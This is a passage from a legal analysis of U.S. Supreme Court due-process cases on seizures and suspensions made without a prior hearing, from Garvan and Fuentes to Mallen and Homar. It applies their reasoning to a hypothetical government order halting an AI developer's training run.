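Stone's list of precedents included the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Trust Co. v. Garvan* (1921). The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 allowed an official called the Alien Property Custodian to demand property that he had determined, after an investigation, to be held for an enemy. American trustees refused to hand over securities connected with German insurance companies, and the Custodian sued for possession. The trustees argued that the securities were not enemy property, because they held them under Massachusetts and Connecticut law to protect American policyholders and creditors, and they asked the court to decide that question first.

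Their lawyers argued that this was not urgent. They said a naval officer who stops a ship has to act on appearances, but an official who only wants to weaken the enemy's finances has "plenty of time for deliberate adjudication", because a court can hold the property while it decides.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes ruled for the Custodian. Congress could authorize immediate seizure of supposed enemy property in wartime, he wrote, "if adequate provision is made for a return in case of mistake." The Act met this condition because the trustees could file a claim as soon as they surrendered the securities, and could sue if they did not get them back within sixty days. They could also sue right away without filing a claim. Once they sued, the government had to keep the securities until a final judgment. Holmes treated the seizure as a way to preserve the property until the case ended.

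He did not answer the lawyers' point about time, although the fighting had ended more than two years earlier. The decision is still easier to accept than *Yakus*, because an owner who won would get the same securities back. Under a price cap, the seller lost income on every sale and probably could not collect the difference from past customers if the Emergency Court later struck the cap down. A developer whose training run stops for six months would also have trouble recovering its losses, so its position is closer to the beef seller's than to the trustees'.

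### What depended on the war

*Stoehr v. Wallace* (1921), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided five weeks after *Garvan*, treated the Trading with the Enemy Act as strictly a war measure, based on Congress's power to declare war and make rules about captures. The 1944 opinions contain similar limits. Stone approved the ban on temporary relief "in the special circumstances of this case" and described Congress as guardian of the nation's interest in time of war. Douglas held that the Emergency Price Control Act did all that due process requires "under the war emergency". That Act was also temporary, expiring on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it.

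Other parts of the reasoning carry over into peacetime, because taxes, spoiled food and a judge's discretion to refuse an injunction have no connection with war. Congress has since passed ordinary regulatory laws, including the Clean Air Act, that require challenges to be brought in a single court by a short deadline, although a court reviewing an air-pollution rule can usually suspend it during the review. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), a prosecution under that Act, Justice Powell wrote separately that *Yakus* might be distinguishable as a case about Congress's war powers.

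The most defensible reading is that the government may often postpone judicial review in peacetime, but may bar courts from granting any interim relief, as the 1942 Act did, only in an emergency roughly on the scale of wartime inflation. National security may count as such an emergency without a declared war, as the government argued in its 2026 disputes with Anthropic, but neither *Yakus* nor *Willingham* decides whether it does.

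### Rules for thousands and orders for one

In *Willingham*, Douglas relied on *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board* (1915), a peacetime case. Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by forty percent without hearing from the owners. Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in it, and their protection lies in their power over those who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), in which the Court had required a hearing for landowners charged by the city for paving a street, because those owners were few and the city had set each one's share on individual grounds.

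The number of people affected matters partly because hearings take time. Hearings for every landlord in twenty-eight areas would have delayed the caps by months or years, while a hearing for one company might take days. Large groups also have more political protection. Landlords can organize and vote, and officials who impose a bad rule on thousands of people will hear complaints from many of them. A single company, particularly an unpopular one, has less of that protection, and an official who wants to punish it can do so without burdening anyone else.

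A hearing is also more useful when the decision depends on facts about one party. The Administrator could learn from surveys whether rents in Macon had risen, and no individual landlord knew much more about that than he did. But if the government stops a training run because it believes a particular model is dangerous, the developer probably has most of the relevant evidence, such as test results and details of its safeguards. Officials who act without hearing from the developer are more likely to make a mistake that a short conversation would have prevented.

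In his *Willingham* dissent, Roberts noted that under laws on railroad rates and unfair competition, an agency could apply a vague standard to a particular company only after a complaint, an answer, a hearing and findings that a court could review. He thought these procedures made the vague standards tolerable. When an agency wrote general rules instead, he wanted Congress to give it clear limits.

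*Willingham* involved both a general rule and an individual order. The cap on rents in Macon applied generally, but the order Mrs. Willingham challenged covered only her three apartments and depended on the rents of comparable ones. The Court discussed the two together, perhaps because the Rent Director was applying one formula to many landlords. A lawyer defending a halt order could cite the case to argue that an individual order needs no prior hearing if it carries out a general program. The argument is weaker if the program covers only a handful of developers, because the government could hold hearings for all of them without defeating the program.

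The government could also try to write a rule that currently covers only one company, such as a ban on training runs above a size that nobody else has reached. Under Holmes's distinction, a court would probably ask why officials had chosen that size. If they had general evidence about the risk of large runs, and other developers would soon reach the limit, the ban would look like legislation. If they had picked the number to catch one model they distrusted, the company would have a good argument that it was entitled to an individual hearing, and the government would have to show that even a brief one would have come too late.

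## The three conditions stated in Fuentes v. Shevin

In *Yakus*, Stone required only that a compelling public interest justify summary action. Later courts adopted a stricter set of three conditions, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972). In that case, private sellers, rather than a government agency, had used state law to take household goods back from their customers, and the Court held that the customers were entitled to a hearing first.

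### A stove, a stereo and a child's toys

Margarita Fuentes, who lived in Florida, bought a gas stove and then a stereo from Firestone on installments. Together they cost about $500, plus more than $100 in financing charges. She had paid for over a year and still owed about $200 when she and Firestone disagreed about servicing the stove. Firestone sued in small claims court to get both items back. It also filled in the blanks on a form for a writ of replevin, which orders a sheriff to seize goods that someone is allegedly keeping wrongfully. The court clerk signed and stamped the form before Fuentes had received a summons. Later that day a deputy sheriff and a Firestone agent took the stove and the stereo from her home.

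Florida required an applicant for a writ to file a lawsuit, assert in general terms a right to the goods, and post a bond for twice their value. Pennsylvania, whose law the Court considered in the same opinion, required only the bond and a sworn statement of the goods' value. The applicant did not have to sue or even claim a right to the goods. During a custody dispute, a deputy sheriff who knew the forms used this procedure against his former wife, Rosa Washington, to obtain a writ for their son's clothes, furniture and toys.

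In both states, a person whose goods were seized could recover them by posting a double bond within three days. Fuentes asserted that nobody did so in any of the 442 replevin cases in Dade County's small claims courts in 1969.

The Court struck down both laws by four votes to three. Justices Lewis Powell and William Rehnquist, who had joined the Court after the argument, took no part. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that a bond shows only how strongly the applicant believes in his own case, and that people who sue are often sincerely wrong. A later hearing could return the goods or award damages, but it could not undo an arbitrary seizure. The lower courts had thought a stove and a stereo too minor to deserve a prior hearing. Stewart declined to rank possessions by how necessary they are, because the Fourteenth Amendment protects "property" generally.

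### What the earlier seizures had in common

*Fuentes* required a hearing before Firestone could take a stereo, so Stewart had to explain why Chicago's inspectors could destroy 47 barrels of poultry without one. His explanation became the standard statement of when the government can act without a hearing. In *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp.* (1969), a case about freezing a debtor's wages, the U.S. Supreme Court had already said that summary procedure may be enough in "extraordinary situations", and had cited four older cases. Stewart described what such situations had in common.

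The Court had allowed outright seizure without a prior hearing in only a few situations, he wrote, and those seizures shared three features:

1. **Public interest.** The seizure was "directly necessary to secure an important governmental or general public interest."
2. **Prompt action.** There was "a special need for very prompt action."
3. **Official control.** The state kept "strict control over its monopoly of legitimate force". A government official started each seizure, and it was that official's job to decide whether the facts of the case made it necessary and justified under "a narrowly drawn statute".

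These are the Fuentes conditions. Stewart then named the purposes for which the Court had allowed such seizures, with the cases for each.

| Purpose of the seizure | Cases Stewart cited |
|---|---|
| Collecting federal taxes | *Phillips* (1931) |
| Meeting the needs of a war | *Garvan*, *Stoehr* and *United States v. Pfitsch* (all 1921) |
| Preventing the economic disaster of a bank failure | *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947) |
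| Protecting the public from misbranded drugs | *Ewing* (1950) |
| Protecting the public from contaminated food | *Cold Storage* (1908) |

The earlier cases do not fit the three conditions neatly. The statute in *Phillips* postponed only the court hearing, and the trial judges in *Ewing* found no emergency. Stewart nevertheless counted *Ewing* among the seizures that needed very prompt action. A company resisting summary action can therefore quote his conditions, but the government can respond with the facts of *Ewing*, which he approved.

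The wartime price and rent cases are missing from the table, probably because Stewart was describing outright seizures and the Administrator had seized nothing. Stewart said in a footnote that other kinds of deprivation may also require a prior hearing. He added that for interests such as government employment, the Court had required an unusually important governmental need to justify acting without one. He did not say whether all three conditions apply to an order that leaves property with its owner but forbids its use, as a halt order would.

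### How the two state laws failed

Neither law met any of the conditions. Both served private gain, since seizing a stove might help someone collect a debt or get revenge but did nothing for public health or a war. They also covered every dispute over possession, urgent or not. Stewart accepted that a creditor might sometimes show an immediate danger that a debtor would destroy or hide the goods, but neither state had limited its law to such cases. No official decided whether the claim had any basis or whether the seizure could wait, so the state, Stewart wrote, "acts largely in the dark."

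Justice Stewart used the same three considerations to explain why the police need not hold a hearing before they search a house under a warrant. A warrant generally serves an important public need, a suspect who had notice could destroy the evidence, and a warrant requires a showing of probable cause.

Stewart wrote that the ordinary burdens of a hearing cannot outweigh the constitutional right to one, even though hearings always take time, effort and money. But he left states free to design short, inexpensive hearings, provided that the hearings tested whether the creditor's claim was at least probably valid. He also expected that many debtors with no defense would not ask for a hearing.

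Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the hearing would achieve little. A seller wants the customer to keep paying, so it has a financial reason not to invent a default, and it would not lightly pay for a lawsuit and a bond. Meanwhile the buyer keeps using and wearing out goods that the seller may be entitled to. White predicted that requiring hearings would make credit scarcer or more expensive. Fuentes's own case is some evidence against him, because her dispute with Firestone was about whether it had serviced the stove, which a seller's form would leave out. White also argued more broadly that due process has no automatic test and depends on the government function and the private interest involved. Four years later the Court adopted much the same approach in *Mathews*.

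### The yacht

The Court first applied the conditions to a government seizure in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974). Pearson had leased a pleasure yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico in March 1971. In May 1972 the authorities found marijuana on board and charged one of the lessees with a drug offense. On July 11 the police seized the yacht, without notice or a hearing, under a law providing for forfeiture (the loss of property to the government because someone used it in a crime). Officials notified the lessees, the only people with a registered interest in the yacht. The lessees did not contest the seizure within the fifteen days allowed, and the government kept the yacht, worth $19,800, for its own use. Pearson had known nothing about the drugs and learned of the forfeiture when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent.

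A lower court, relying mainly on *Fuentes*, held that Pearson should have had notice and a hearing before the seizure. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brennan, who had joined Stewart's opinion in *Fuentes*, quoted the three conditions and went through them in order:

- Seizing the yacht gave the Puerto Rican courts power over it for the forfeiture case, and so helped prevent further illegal use and enforce the criminal law.
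- Advance warning might have defeated the seizure, because the owner of a yacht can sail it to another jurisdiction, hide it or destroy it.
- Government officials, and not self-interested private parties, decided whether the statute justified a seizure.

Stewart himself agreed with this part of the opinion. Justice William O. Douglas disagreed and questioned the need for very prompt action when the police had waited more than two months to seize the yacht. As far as he could tell, they had found only one marijuana cigarette.

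His objection is good if the urgency came from what the lessees might do with the yacht in the meantime, but it doesn't answer Brennan's main point about the effect of a warning. A yacht that has sat at its dock for two months can still leave on the night its owner receives a notice. The urgency in *Cold Storage* was different, because the supposed danger there was that someone would eat the poultry while the city waited. The risk of flight also ends sooner, since nobody can sail the yacht away once the police hold it. That risk therefore justifies skipping the prior hearing but not a long wait for the later one.

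Brennan was less careful about official control. Stewart had required a narrowly drawn statute and a decision about the particular instance, but Brennan was satisfied because officials, not private parties, had made the decision. He did not ask whether those officials were disinterested, even though their government kept the yacht.

*Calero-Toledo* remains good law. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about cars that police had seized in drug cases, Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited it for the rule that states may immediately seize movable property subject to forfeiture if someone could otherwise remove, destroy or conceal it before a hearing. The owners must then get a timely forfeiture hearing, but they have no right to a separate preliminary hearing.

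### Requirements, or things to weigh

Only four justices supported *Fuentes*, and the Court soon narrowed it. In *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1974), decided two days before *Calero-Toledo*, White wrote for a majority that upheld a Louisiana seizure procedure because a judge controlled it from beginning to end. Powell agreed with the result and thought it fair to say that the Court had overruled *Fuentes* to the extent that it had narrowed it. A year later the Court reversed a Georgia decision on freezing a debtor's assets, partly because the state court had not taken account of *Fuentes*. The decision therefore survived, but its reach was uncertain when Powell wrote *Mathews* in 1976. There the Court described *Fuentes* as requiring only something more than a one-sided application to a clerk in a dispute between private parties.

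The conditions and the *Mathews* test overlap a good deal. The public interest and the need for prompt action both belong to the government's interest, the last of the *Mathews* factors, and official control under a narrow statute bears on the risk of error. But *Mathews* also counts the ordinary cost of holding hearings and the size of the private loss, both of which Stewart had excluded. He thought the size of the loss was relevant to the form of the hearing but not to whether there must be one.

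If the conditions are still requirements, the government must meet all of them to skip a prior hearing, and a strong showing on one cannot make up for failure on another. Stewart's statement that the exceptions must be "truly unusual" supports this reading, as does the way Brennan checked the conditions one at a time. The Wisconsin Law Journal's *00-6567 Dusenbery v. U.S* (2002), a digest of a case about the notice owed to a prisoner, also records the Court's statement that it had never viewed *Mathews* as an all-embracing test. In *Culley*, Kavanaugh likewise declined to weigh the *Mathews* factors afresh because two forfeiture decisions had settled the question. These statements show only that *Mathews* leaves some older rules in place, not that the *Fuentes* conditions are among them.

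Other opinions treat the conditions as evidence in weighing the *Mathews* factors. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), a case on suspending drivers' licenses, the U.S. Supreme Court held that those factors decide whether a hearing must come before or after the deprivation. It said that when prompt review is available afterward, officials generally need only a reasonably reliable basis for thinking that the facts justify their action. Stewart, who wrote *Fuentes*, and Brennan, who wrote *Calero-Toledo*, dissented.

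The fullest support for weighing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). Federal officials had seized a house without notice more than four years after police found drugs there, and the Court ruled for the owner. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, began from the rule that only extraordinary situations justify postponing the hearing, then used the Mathews factors to decide whether this was one. He treated the "pressing need for prompt action" as part of the government's interest, one of those factors, and cited the page of *Fuentes* that lists the conditions.

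Chief Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, said that the Court had devised *Mathews* for modern benefit programs and should not apply it to forfeiture, which had a long history of its own. He went back to Brennan's three considerations and found all three present. The seizure served the fight against illegal drugs, an owner with notice might damage the buildings, and government officials had made the decision.

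The two approaches led to opposite results on the same facts, and the one that relied on the conditions favored the government. This is partly because the conditions don't include the owner's loss, whereas Kennedy gave great weight to a person's control of his home. The two justices also disagreed about how strictly to read the need for prompt action. For Rehnquist, it was enough that an owner could damage a building. Kennedy thought the government could usually protect itself without seizing the house, for example by recording a notice to prevent a sale or getting a court order against destroying it.

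Since *Good* is the later decision and had a majority, a court today would probably start with the *Mathews* factors, but that does not make urgency optional. Kennedy's opinion required the government to show exigent circumstances before it seizes real property without notice. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has read his opinion as keeping the rule about extraordinary situations and using *Mathews* to apply it. When officials give no warning and the loss is serious, the need for prompt action still works much like a requirement, while the public interest and official control are easier to treat as matters of degree.

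*Mackey* is consistent with this, even though the Court there did not require an emergency on the particular night. A suspension lasted ninety days at most, a driver could get an immediate hearing by walking into a local office, and the arresting officer would usually have heard the driver's side already. Each of these protections reduces the private loss or the risk of error, and so reduces the urgency the government has to prove. A developer could argue that it has none of them if officials stop its training run for months and hold no hearing until the halt is nearly over.

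## Suspended licenses and suspended bank officers

Someone whose license or job the government has suspended can argue that officials should have held a hearing before acting, or that they took too long to hold one afterwards. In cases from 1977 to 1997 involving drivers, a horse trainer, a banker and a police officer, the Supreme Court never required a full hearing before the suspension, partly because officials in each case had relied on more than their own suspicion. But it held that the later hearing must be prompt, and the trainer won on that ground.

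### A truck driver's points

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dixon v. Love* (1977) concerned a Chicago truck driver named Love. Illinois suspended his license in 1969 for three traffic convictions within a year, and again in 1970 because he had driven while suspended. Police arrested him twice for speeding in August 1974 and cited him a third time in February 1975. In March the state warned him by letter that he would lose his license if convicted a third time. Four days later a court convicted him, and on June 3 he received notice that his license would be revoked on June 6.

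Illinois law let the Secretary of State, the official in charge of licensing, revoke a driver's license without a prior hearing on any of eighteen grounds. The Secretary revoked Love's license for repeated convictions that indicated "disrespect for the traffic laws", a test that is vague by itself but that the Secretary had made more specific by regulation. Each offense carried points, the point total set the length of a suspension, and a third suspension within ten years led automatically to revocation. A driver who disagreed could request a full hearing in writing, and the Secretary then had twenty days to schedule one for a date "as early as practical". Love sued on June 5 without requesting a hearing, and a special three-judge court ruled for him because *Bell v. Burson* had required a hearing before a suspension.

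The Court reversed in an opinion by Justice Harry Blackmun. Applying the *Mathews* factors, he conceded that Love was in one way worse off than Eldridge, since a government can pay wrongly withheld benefits later but can't give back months of driving. Illinois reduced the harm by offering restricted permits to commercial drivers and in cases of hardship, and Love had one by late July. The risk of error was small because a driver could contest each charge in court before it counted against him. The Secretary might still make a clerical mistake, but a letter would fix that. Love didn't dispute any of his convictions, so a prior hearing would only have let him ask for leniency. Illinois also wanted dangerous drivers off the road quickly, whereas the law in *Bell* was meant only to ensure that drivers could pay for accidents.

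Blackmun also thought the points system fairer than having an official judge each driver's attitude. Justice John Paul Stevens, concurring, noted that the Court had not rejected the lower court's view that officials may not revoke a license on their own one-sided finding of "disrespect". It had only concluded that Love lost his license under the automatic rule. The case therefore helps an agency that has committed in advance to acting on objective facts, but offers little to one that acts on a general impression of danger.

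### Refusing a breath test

Donald Montrym, who had no string of convictions, was in a collision in Acton, Massachusetts, on the evening of May 15, 1976. A police officer noticed his glassy eyes, slurred speech and smell of alcohol and arrested him for drunk driving. Montrym refused a breath test at 8:45. About twenty minutes later, after consulting a lawyer, he asked for one, but the police declined to give it.

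Massachusetts suspended the license of any driver who refused a breath test after a drunk-driving arrest. The officer had to report the refusal under penalty of perjury, another witness and the police chief had to endorse the report, and the Registrar of Motor Vehicles then had to suspend the license for ninety days. On June 2 a state judge dismissed the drunk-driving charge, apparently because the police had turned down Montrym's later request to take the test. His lawyer told the Registrar about the dismissal but didn't enclose a certified copy of the order, and the Registrar suspended the license on June 7.

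In *Mackey v. Montrym* the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the statute by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought the officer's report reliable enough to act on because the officer had seen the refusal himself and risked a lawsuit if the arrest was unlawful and prosecution if he lied. The Registrar said drivers could get an immediate hearing and a decision within a day or two. Montrym thought seven to ten days more realistic, but he had never used the procedure. Burger also worried that if drivers had a right to a prior hearing, a drunk driver could refuse the test, demand a hearing and keep driving until it was over.

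Justice Stewart answered in dissent that the state was punishing a refusal to cooperate, not responding to an emergency. The facts support him, since Massachusetts did not summarily suspend drivers who took the test, and Montrym kept his license for twenty-three days after his arrest. Stewart also distinguished Love's case, because Love could have had a trial on each of his charges. The case against Montrym rested only on the police account of their encounter with him, and he disputed part of it. He said nobody had given him the warning about the ninety-day penalty that the statute required.

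The speed of the later hearing is a better argument for the decision, since a driver with a good case would lose his license for perhaps a week. In *Illinois v. Batchelder* (1983), the driver could have a hearing before losing his license, and the U.S. Supreme Court required even less of the police at the outset. It held that the arresting officer's sworn statement did not have to give the specific evidence of drunkenness.

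### A horse called Be Alert

On the day it decided *Mackey*, the U.S. Supreme Court also decided *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), which concerned a hearing that might come too late to be useful. John Barchi was a harness-racing trainer in New York. One of his horses, Be Alert, finished second at Monticello Raceway on June 22, 1976. Two days later a steward of the state racing board told him that the horse's urine had tested positive for a drug. Barchi said he was innocent and passed two lie-detector tests. On July 8 the steward suspended his license for fifteen days, starting July 10.

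Under the board's rules, a positive test created a presumption that the trainer had drugged the horse or failed to guard it properly, and the trainer could try to rebut it. State law entitled him to a hearing on request, but it set no deadline for it, gave the board thirty days afterwards to decide, and kept the suspension in force throughout.

Justice White, writing for five justices, held that New York did not need a full hearing before suspending Barchi. The state could impose an interim suspension to protect the integrity of the sport once it had probable cause to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that the trainer had been at least careless. At that stage it could rely on its testing official's statement, even though nobody had yet challenged it. White added that Barchi had known of the accusation for sixteen days before the suspension began and had given investigators his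 side more than once.

Those sixteen days may matter a good deal. In 1983 New York's highest court, in an opinion by Judge Meyer, accepted that due process does not always require a hearing before a suspension. But it found a violation where a racing association had barred a licensed jockey from its tracks without a hearing or notice of the accusation against him.

All nine justices in *Barchi* agreed that New York's procedure for the later hearing was inadequate. Barchi was as likely as not to serve his whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. White saw little reason for the delay, and New York had not offered one. If a trainer was drugging horses, the racing board had as much interest as anyone in finding out quickly. Barchi was therefore entitled to a hearing that would begin and end "without appreciable delay", and his suspension was invalid because he had no assurance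 of one. His failure to request the state's hearing did not count against him, because he was challenging the procedure itself.

Justice Brennan, writing for the other four, explained that even a fifteen-day suspension could do serious harm. Owners who want to keep racing their horses send them to another trainer at once, and often leave them there to avoid disrupting their care again. A trainer could lose in two weeks the clients he had gained over a career. Brennan concluded that the full hearing must come before the suspension or immediately after it, while it can still prevent the harm. A company whose customers or staff would leave during a stoppage could make the same argument, although only four justices signed it. The company would also need evidence, whereas in Barchi's case the state did not dispute that such losses were often irreparable.

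Under a New York law that took effect in September 1976, a state agency could suspend a license summarily only if it found that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action" and wrote that finding into its order. It then had to bring the case to a decision promptly. In 1977 a New York court threw out a racetrack veterinarian's suspension because the board had made no such finding. A statute like this may protect a licensee more than the Constitution does, since the Supreme Court let New York suspend Barchi without finding an emergency.

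### A savings association in Long Beach

Bank regulators have a reason to act quickly that racing stewards lack. If depositors hear that officials are investigating their bank, they may all try to withdraw their money, which can ruin the bank within days. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), Justice Jackson of the U.S. Supreme Court relied on this danger to uphold the government's takeover of an entire business.

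On May 20, 1946, the Federal Home Loan Bank Administration, which supervised savings associations, appointed a conservator to take charge of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California without notice or a hearing. The agency alleged that the association was doing business unlawfully and unsafely under unfit managers. Shareholders sued at once, accusing the officials of malice. A three-judge court ruled for them without a trial, removed the conservator and permanently barred the agency from holding its own hearing.

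Jackson called a takeover before any hearing "a drastic procedure". But he thought officials could not preserve a bank's credit while they investigated it, and he noted that supervisors had almost always acted this way. The statute gave officials hardly any guidance on when to take over a bank, so the agency had listed ten grounds in a regulation, such as having fewer assets than debts or refusing to show examiners the books. Jackson found these clear enough because state and federal banking laws had long used similar ones. An agency regulating a new industry would have no such established practice to cite, and Jackson contrasted banking rules with new crimes "in uncharted fields".

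The association demanded a hearing within the fourteen days allowed. The agency granted one and sent a statement of its charges, which included withdrawals by the president without proper vouchers and a director's unlawful removal of a $50,000 cashier's check during an examination. The shareholders then obtained the injunction against the hearing, so nobody ever tested these charges, and Jackson assumed that the agency could prove them. Anyone who sues to stop the later hearing as well as the seizure runs the risk that a court will make the same assumption. Judge Bone wrote in *Home Loan Bank Board v. Mallonee* that the government ordered another hearing in September 1949 and a court blocked that one too.

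Jackson also gave an independent reason for ruling against the shareholders. The association had accepted a federal charter that made it subject to the statute, so it could not keep the charter while attacking its conditions. Justice Rutledge did not join this part, and Justice Douglas agreed only with the result. Jackson's reasoning would not apply to a company that operates without a federal charter or license. He left open what remedies a bank would have if supervisors destroyed its credit "maliciously, wantonly, and without cause". Three years later, in his *Ewing* dissent, he again discussed the use of summary power to do deliberate damage.

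### The indicted banker

Regulators can also suspend one officer and leave the bank open. Congress gave them that power in 1966 for officers charged with a felony involving dishonesty, at first with no hearing before or after the suspension. A federal court held this unconstitutional in 1976, and two years later Congress added a hearing with deadlines. The agency had to hold the hearing within thirty days of a request and decide within sixty days after that, so an officer would wait at most ninety days for a decision. The officer could submit documents and argue in person, but the agency chose whether to hear witnesses.

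James Mallen, president of the Farmers State Bank in Kanawha, Iowa, challenged this procedure in a case that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervises many of the banks that hold them. As the trial judge, O'Brien (1987), in *Mallen v. Federal Deposit Insurance*, described it, the bank had $18 million in assets in a town of 750 people, and Mallen was the largest shareholder in the company that owned most of it. The dispute moved quickly:

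- **December 10, 1986:** A federal grand jury indicted Mallen for false statements to his bank and to the FDIC, about his business interests and about certain loans.
- **January 20, 1987:** The FDIC ordered his suspension. He received the order on January 26.
- **January 30:** His lawyer asked for an immediate hearing with witnesses. The FDIC set one for February 18, nineteen days after the request.
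- **February 6:** Mallen sued.
- **February 17:** O'Brien blocked the suspension, one day before the hearing.

O'Brien accepted that the FDIC did not have to hear Mallen before suspending him, although he said that a suspension six weeks after an indictment "cannot be termed swift". He objected to the wait afterwards. By his count, the agency's regulations added five days to the time allowed and let it delay a decision until April 24, while Mallen's criminal trial was to start on March 16. An acquittal would end the suspension and a conviction would keep him out of banking anyway, so the FDIC could make its hearing pointless by waiting. He called the hearing "a toothless remedy" and thought *Barchi* controlled. The FDIC then offered a hearing on March 9, with an oral ruling about two weeks later, and O'Brien rejected that schedule for the same reason.

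The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Stevens wrote that officials may postpone a hearing in limited cases that demand prompt action, if an important government interest is at stake and there is "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted." He then named the factors that determine how long the person may have to wait for the later hearing and decision:

1. the importance of the private interest, and how much the delay harms it;
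2. the government's justification for the delay, and how it relates to the government's underlying interest;
3. the likelihood that the interim decision was a mistake.

### Why ninety days passed

Stevens agreed that taking away someone's livelihood is serious. But the indictment had already damaged Mallen's reputation, and the suspension was unlikely to damage it much more. Stevens also thought that a suspended officer has an interest in avoiding a hasty decision, because an agency in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place. That doesn't justify a long deadline, because the statute already let an officer ask for more time before the hearing, so a shorter limit on the agency would not have hurt Mallen.

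The government argued that Congress wanted indicted officers kept out of their banks until someone had weighed the evidence. Letting Mallen return before then would endanger depositors just as much as never suspending him. New York, by contrast, had given no reason for making Barchi wait. Still, the need to keep Mallen out until a decision doesn't explain why the decision should take ninety days. The federal strip-mining law, for example, gives officials five days to rule on a request for temporary relief. The FDIC had said it could issue a written decision within thirty days of the hearing, which would have meant a wait of about seven weeks.

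Stevens gave most weight to the indictment. Grand jurors do not work for the FDIC, and they had found probable cause to believe that Mallen had committed a felony. Their independence mattered because one of the charges was that he had lied to the FDIC, and an agency may be quick to believe the worst of someone it thinks has deceived it. The indictment was also strong evidence on the question the FDIC had to decide, because depositors may lose confidence in a bank whose president is under indictment, whether or not he turns out to be guilty. The drug test in *Barchi*, by contrast, came from the state's own testing official and showed only that the horse had a drug in its system, so the state relied on its presumption to hold the trainer responsible.

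Mistakes were also unlikely because officials had to show so little. The FDIC could suspend an indicted officer who "may" threaten depositors or public confidence, a test that Stevens thought easy to satisfy. If a statute let officials halt training whenever a model may endanger the public, they would rarely misapply the test, even if they stopped many harmless models. A court assessing the risk of error in a halt order would therefore have to consider how much the statute required officials to show.

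Stevens thought the date of the criminal trial irrelevant. The trial gave Mallen another forum, and an acquittal would have ended the suspension at once. He distinguished *Barchi* because the trainer might serve his whole penalty before the state had to prove its case. Barchi's suspension lasted fifteen days, and a hearing after that could not restore his lost racing time. Mallen's would last until the criminal case ended or the FDIC lifted it, so a hearing on the ninetieth day might still return him to his job. The same ninety-day wait could therefore be too long for an order that expires after three months. Stevens also held only that a wait of that length would not always violate due process, so a later challenger with better facts might still win.

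### Weeks of delay before a summary suspension

The second Fuentes condition is a need for very prompt action, but the officials in the driver, trainer and banker cases acted less urgently than that would suggest.

| Case | What officials relied on | Days from that event to the suspension | Deadline for the later hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Love* | Court convictions | 67 | Officials had to schedule it within 20 days of a request |
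| *Mackey* | Police report of a refused test | 23 | Available the same day |
| *Barchi* | Laboratory test and a presumption | 16 | None |
| *Mallen* | Grand jury indictment | 47 | 30 days from a request |

In each of these cases there was time for at least an exchange of letters, so the need for promptness was weaker than exigency in the strict sense. The Court was mainly unwilling to leave a driver on the road, or an indicted president in charge of a bank, until officials had finished a full hearing. Five years after *Mallen*, Kennedy was much less willing in *Good* to let the government act before a hearing, but that case involved a house and a far longer delay.

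### An arrest in place of an indictment

The last of these cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), concerned Richard Homar, a police officer at East Stroudsburg University, a state institution in Pennsylvania. On August 26, 1992, the state police arrested him in a drug raid at a family friend's home and charged him with a drug felony. The university suspended him without pay the same day.

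The authorities dropped the charges on September 1, but the university kept him suspended while it investigated. On September 18 two officials met him to hear his side. They said the state police had given them very serious information but did not tell him it included his alleged confession, so he could not respond to it. Five days later the university demoted him to groundskeeper. The next day, after reading the police report, he met the university's president, who upheld the demotion.

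*Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) required a brief hearing before dismissal and remarked that an employer worried about keeping someone at work could suspend him with pay. A federal appeals court relied on that remark to rule that a government employer must always hold some kind of hearing before it suspends an employee without pay. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected the rule. He reasoned that losing some pay for a short time is much less serious than losing a job, so long as the later hearing is prompt. The state also had good reason to immediately remove a police officer facing felony charges, and it did not have to give him paid leave.

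Homar argued that he should have had a chance to influence the official's choice to suspend him. Scalia replied that a suspended employee, unlike a dismissed one, can still ask officials to use their discretion afterwards. The most important factor was again the risk of error. A prior hearing would have tested whether there were reasonable grounds for the suspension, and the arrest and formal charge had already shown that there were.

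Scalia admitted that an indictment gives more reason to believe someone guilty than an arrest and charge do, but he still called the state police an "independent third party", although both they and the university were part of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. On this reading, independence seems to require only that the accuser not be the one who decides on the suspension. An agency that halted a training run because a separate government institute had found the model dangerous could cite *Homar*. The developer could answer that a criminal charge has consequences of its own, and that police and prosecutors do not bring one merely to help an employer justify a suspension. A report written at the agency's request is easier to tailor to the result the agency wants.

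At the end of the opinion, Scalia wrote that once the charges against Homar were dropped, the risk of a mistaken suspension "increased substantially". The university's side conceded that a prompt hearing would probably have been worthwhile. University officials apparently learned on September 2 that the charges were gone, but they did not meet Homar until September 18. Scalia sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether that was too slow, since no lower court had considered the question. He contrasted Homar's position with the ninety days in *Mallen*, where the Court had found factors that reduced the risk of error. So officials who could at first have taken weeks to arrange a hearing may have to hold one much sooner if the evidence that justified acting without one is withdrawn or discredited. If officials halted a training run because of an outside laboratory's report and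 the laboratory then withdrew the report, the developer could cite this passage to demand an immediate hearing.

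## Orders to stop mining at once: Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining

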